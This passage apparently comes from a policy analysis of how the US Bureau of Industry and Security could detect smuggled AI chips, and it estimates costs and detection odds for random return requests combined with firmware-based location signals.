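Most diverted chips should be in the silent group, because disconnecting a chip is much easier than faking its location. By focusing its requests on that group, BIS could detect a smaller smuggling operation with the same number of requests. The sample of answering chips would reliably detect faked locations only if the faking were on a very large scale, but BIS could move more requests to that group if it found even one convincingly faked location.

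Honest owners would also have a reason to connect their chips, because each year BIS would request about 1 in 7,000 of the chips that respond for inspection, compared with 1 in 750 of those that don't. BIS would still need to excuse secure data centres from connecting, and might offer them an on-site check instead.

If BIS requested a chip that answers landmarks, a landmark could supply the immediate proof of location suggested earlier, so the owner could have several days to mail the chip. If the owner could not produce a chip that still seemed to be answering from Malaysia, BIS would have reason to suspect a stolen key or false timings. For chips that don't answer, BIS would still need to set a short deadline, hold a video call or send an official to collect the chip.

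Signals would also speed up the response to a large diversion. If a front company moved 6,400 chips to China, BIS could see them all go silent within days, whereas the first random request for one of them would come after about four months on average. But ordinary faults would also silence many chips. If 1 per cent of the 3.5 million were offline at any time, BIS would see 35,000 silent chips, far too many to request the return of them all. It could send automatic queries to their owners and reserve return requests for chips whose silence remained unexplained and a random sample of the others.

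At the illustrative prices used earlier, the combined system would cost $20.3 million to $30.3 million a year, plus up to $1 million for firmware. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to write the firmware and set up the landmarks, so the government might not pay for all of this. BIS should still run some landmarks itself so it doesn't depend on Nvidia for both the keys and the timings.

The benefit depends on how many chips can respond. If only 1 million could, and BIS sent all 1,250 half-yearly requests to the other 4 million, about 7,400 chips would still have to be diverted for BIS to have a 90 per cent chance of detection, compared with 9,200 without any signals. BIS would therefore rely mainly on return requests at first, and could use more of them to check the signals as owners replaced older chips.
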